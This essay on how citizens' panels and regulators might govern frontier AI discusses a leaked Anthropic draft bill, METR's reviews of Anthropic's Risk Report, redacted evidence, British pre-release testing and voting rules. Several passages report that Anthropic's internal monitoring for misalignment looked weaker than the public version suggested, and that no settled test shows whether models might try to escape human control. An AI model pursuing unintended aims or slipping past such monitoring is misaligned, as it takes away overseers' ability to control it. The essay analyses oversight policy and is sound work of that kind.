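Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, objected that evaluators who needed no licence would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That is plausible, because the export controls the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June do not require a court's permission in advance.

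Anthropic's defence has some merit. A spokesperson said the bill contained proposals that the company had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary critical of the company, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. The commentary also reproduces a reply by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. The episode shows how early and how precisely a developer can shape a bill's wording, but not that Anthropic opposes regulation.

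The critics got a result. Within four days of publication, Anthropic had told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". But the critics could object only because somebody had leaked the draft. A public panel's proposals are usually open from the start, so a company can prepare its response while keeping its own text private. A legislature that consulted the public could reduce this advantage by publishing every draft it received from a developer.

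### Evidence that only the company has

In the Uber case, people could ride in the cars before they voted, and a member of the public could ask which company insured them. But the most important evidence about frontier AI often concerns models that nobody outside the developer has used. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. One of them, Model 2, was unreleased and slightly more capable overall than the best of the others.

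METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the internal version of the report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A citizens' panel that had read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, however carefully its members deliberated.

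The report's section on automated research had a similar problem. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close it was to two and how uncertain it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, and also said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

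Publishing everything has drawbacks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. People who worry about a race between developers might well agree with that reason, although the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead.

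A panel could instead rely on an evaluator who has read the private version and can warn it when the public one misleads. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic has since given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and given up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Under the earlier terms, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole October review, though it redacted none of it. But Anthropic granted the new access voluntarily, so a regulator that wanted to rely on such access would need a law guaranteeing it.

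### Companies abroad and the threat to withhold products

Uber was a foreign company, but its drivers and cars were in Taiwan, where the police could stop them. A frontier developer can serve a country from data centres elsewhere.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, but only with the developers' consent. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its newest model (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). It later emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the institute until the American government had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

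The White House reportedly dropped the request within weeks (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), and a British minister told Stan that testing would continue (*UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

Britain regained its access after a decision in Washington, with no change in British law. Even if a British citizens' assembly had voted unanimously for pre-release tests that September, the institute would have had no power to run them on Anthropic's model.

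Parliament could give the institute that power by making tests a condition of selling a model in Britain. A developer could then comply or keep its product out of the country. Companies do sometimes withhold products. The licence for Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, denied companies and individuals based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models directly. In Canada, Meta has blocked news on its platforms since 2023 rather than pay publishers under a new law, although Google, facing the same law, agreed to pay C$100 million a year.

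A developer's threat to leave a country is more or less credible depending largely on how much it earns there. If the tests cost $50 million a year, a developer with $20 million of annual profit in a small market would lose money by staying, while one with $1 billion of annual profit in the EU would comply. But after paying for the European tests, the developer could give the small country the same results at little extra cost, so it would no longer have a reason to leave.

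The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European rules the Brussels effect. The effect should be strongest for duties tied to training, because a developer usually trains one model for all markets. It should be weaker for rules on what a model may answer, because a company can vary the answers by country. The public in a small country can therefore most easily get terms that a large market already requires, and has much less power to insist on new ones.

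### Models that change faster than the rules

METR published its misalignment review 97 days after the cutoff date for the list of models in Anthropic's report. By then Anthropic had announced a newer model, Mythos 5.1, so even evaluators with private evidence were assessing an outdated list.

A public process can take much longer. Each round of opinion-gathering in vTaiwan lasts at least a month, and Taiwan's AI Basic Act took 17 months from public consultation to final vote. But Konya's team drafted and tested a policy with the public in about two weeks. Most of the delay comes from the legal steps after consultation, which lawmakers would have to shorten to get faster rules.

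A rule can also outlast any one model if it refers to what a model can do. For example, a panel could decide that any model able to give expert-level help with a biological weapon must pass an outside review before release. The regulator could then update the tests for each new model without asking the panel again. People's views on whether such a model needs a review will probably change more slowly than the models do.

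Who is harmed by a delay matters as much as how long it lasts. A slow process doesn't hurt a developer that may release its model while officials are still considering it. If the developer must wait for their decision, it has a reason to supply evidence quickly, but users also have to wait for any benefits the model would bring.

### When a company's agreement is required

vTaiwan sought rough consensus among the people an issue affected, and American negotiated rulemaking normally requires that no committee member dissent. If frontier developers count as parties whose agreement is necessary, each of them can block a rule.

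Suppose 100 citizens chosen by lot and five developers discuss how long a developer should have to wait between publishing a model's test results and releasing the model. There is no waiting period now.

| Proposed wait | Citizens who accept it | Developers who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 92 of 100 | 4 of 5 |
| 14 days | 85 of 100 | 3 of 5 |
| 30 days | 72 of 100 | 1 of 5 |

The outcome depends on how the organisers count the developers.

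| Decision rule | Longest wait that passes |
|---|---|
| Two thirds of all 105 participants | 30 days |
| Two thirds of citizens, while developers testify but do not vote | 30 days |
| Two thirds of citizens and a majority of developers | 14 days |
| Two thirds of citizens and every developer | None |

Five developers among 105 voters have little influence if every vote counts equally. They gain power when the organisers treat them as a separate group that must consent. If that consent must be unanimous, one developer can block a week's wait that 92 citizens and four of its competitors would accept. It could also withhold consent until it wins a concession, such as an exemption for models it uses internally.

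Pol.is has no formal veto, but its scoring could have a similar effect. If the software placed the five developers in a group of their own, the 7-day wait would score about 0.65 and the 30-day wait about 0.20, so the ranking would favour the weakest proposal. Five voters would rarely form their own group, but a company could make such a group more likely by asking its staff to take part.

The companies are worth hearing because they know which tests are practical and may comply more willingly with a rule they helped to write. They can share what they know by testifying, without getting a veto, just as both sides in a jury trial present evidence but neither joins the jury. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion likewise heard from campaigners on both sides before its members voted. If a developer testifies that a 30-day wait is unworkable, the panel can ask why, shorten the wait or keep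 it.

Developers' testimony is hard to check when they hold most of the evidence. A panel could require them to show an independent evaluator the data behind any factual claim, and give less weight to claims without such support. Requiring the companies' agreement makes sense for a contract or a voluntary code, which binds only companies that sign, but a statute does not need it. Taiwan's parliament, for example, raised the fines on Uber without Uber's consent.

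### Why a few companies are easier to regulate

A regulator overseeing only a few companies also has advantages that Taiwan's officials lacked with thousands of drivers or online sellers. In a single exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A legislature could summon the heads of all four on the same day. If three of the companies published the results of a test and the fourth did not, the omission would be obvious. Taiwan named the four companies covered by its law on scam advertisements and then fined one of them repeatedly.

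Large developers have assets to seize and reputations to protect, and they can't easily close and reopen under another name. Anthropic has also filed to sell shares to the public, which will expose it to American securities law. A company that misleads investors about a material risk can face penalties and lawsuits, even where no AI law requires it to tell anyone else about that risk.

The developers also compete with each other, so they may be less united than Olson's example assumes. A company that already runs expensive tests has a reason to want its rivals to run them too. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which responsible practice by a leading company raises the standard for the industry. That is a flattering description of a commercial position, but a regulator can use the motive whether or not it is noble. The companies still share other interests, such as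 low fines and the protection of trade secrets.

The same closeness brings a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Its staff would deal with the same few firms every week, depend on them for information and perhaps hope to work for them. A public panel could help reduce this risk because its members serve for a short time and have no career in the industry to protect.

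### What the public can decide and what experts can test

Many people would leave catastrophic risks to expert regulators, as countries already do with aircraft safety. Most citizens cannot judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and some of the evidence is too dangerous to show them. Popular opinion is also a poor guide to rare events, and a regulator may have to act within days.

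But experts who can estimate a risk have no special authority to decide how much of it other people should bear. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that, for someone living near a nuclear plant, the risk of dying in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. Engineers now use a related target of no more than about one case of serious core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation. The commission set its goal itself, after public comment, but an ordinary person can understand that goal and argue that it is too strict or too lax, whereas very few could have worked out the engineering target.

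This division of work is harder to apply to frontier AI because experts do not yet have reliable tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Good results on existing tests may only show that training taught a model to do well on them. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, or roughly 1 per cent a year. A panel could easily decide that this is far too high and set a limit of one in a million, but no evaluator could currently certify that a developer had met it.

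The public could more usefully decide what should happen when experts are unsure. METR's best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but it also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". On the same evidence, those models would pass a rule that allows release unless evaluators think a model is dangerous, but fail one that requires evaluators to confidently rule out misalignment first. Choosing between these rules means weighing safety against the benefits of the models.

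A panel of citizens could make that choice, and experts could then judge whether a developer's evidence met the standard. Their tasks would overlap somewhat, since experts also make value judgements when they choose which dangers to test for. The panel would also need to hear about the possible downsides of the stricter standard, including a delay of unknown length for medical research and other uses its members might care about. Without that information, nearly everyone would probably agree that AI should be safe, but the regulator would still not know which models to stop.
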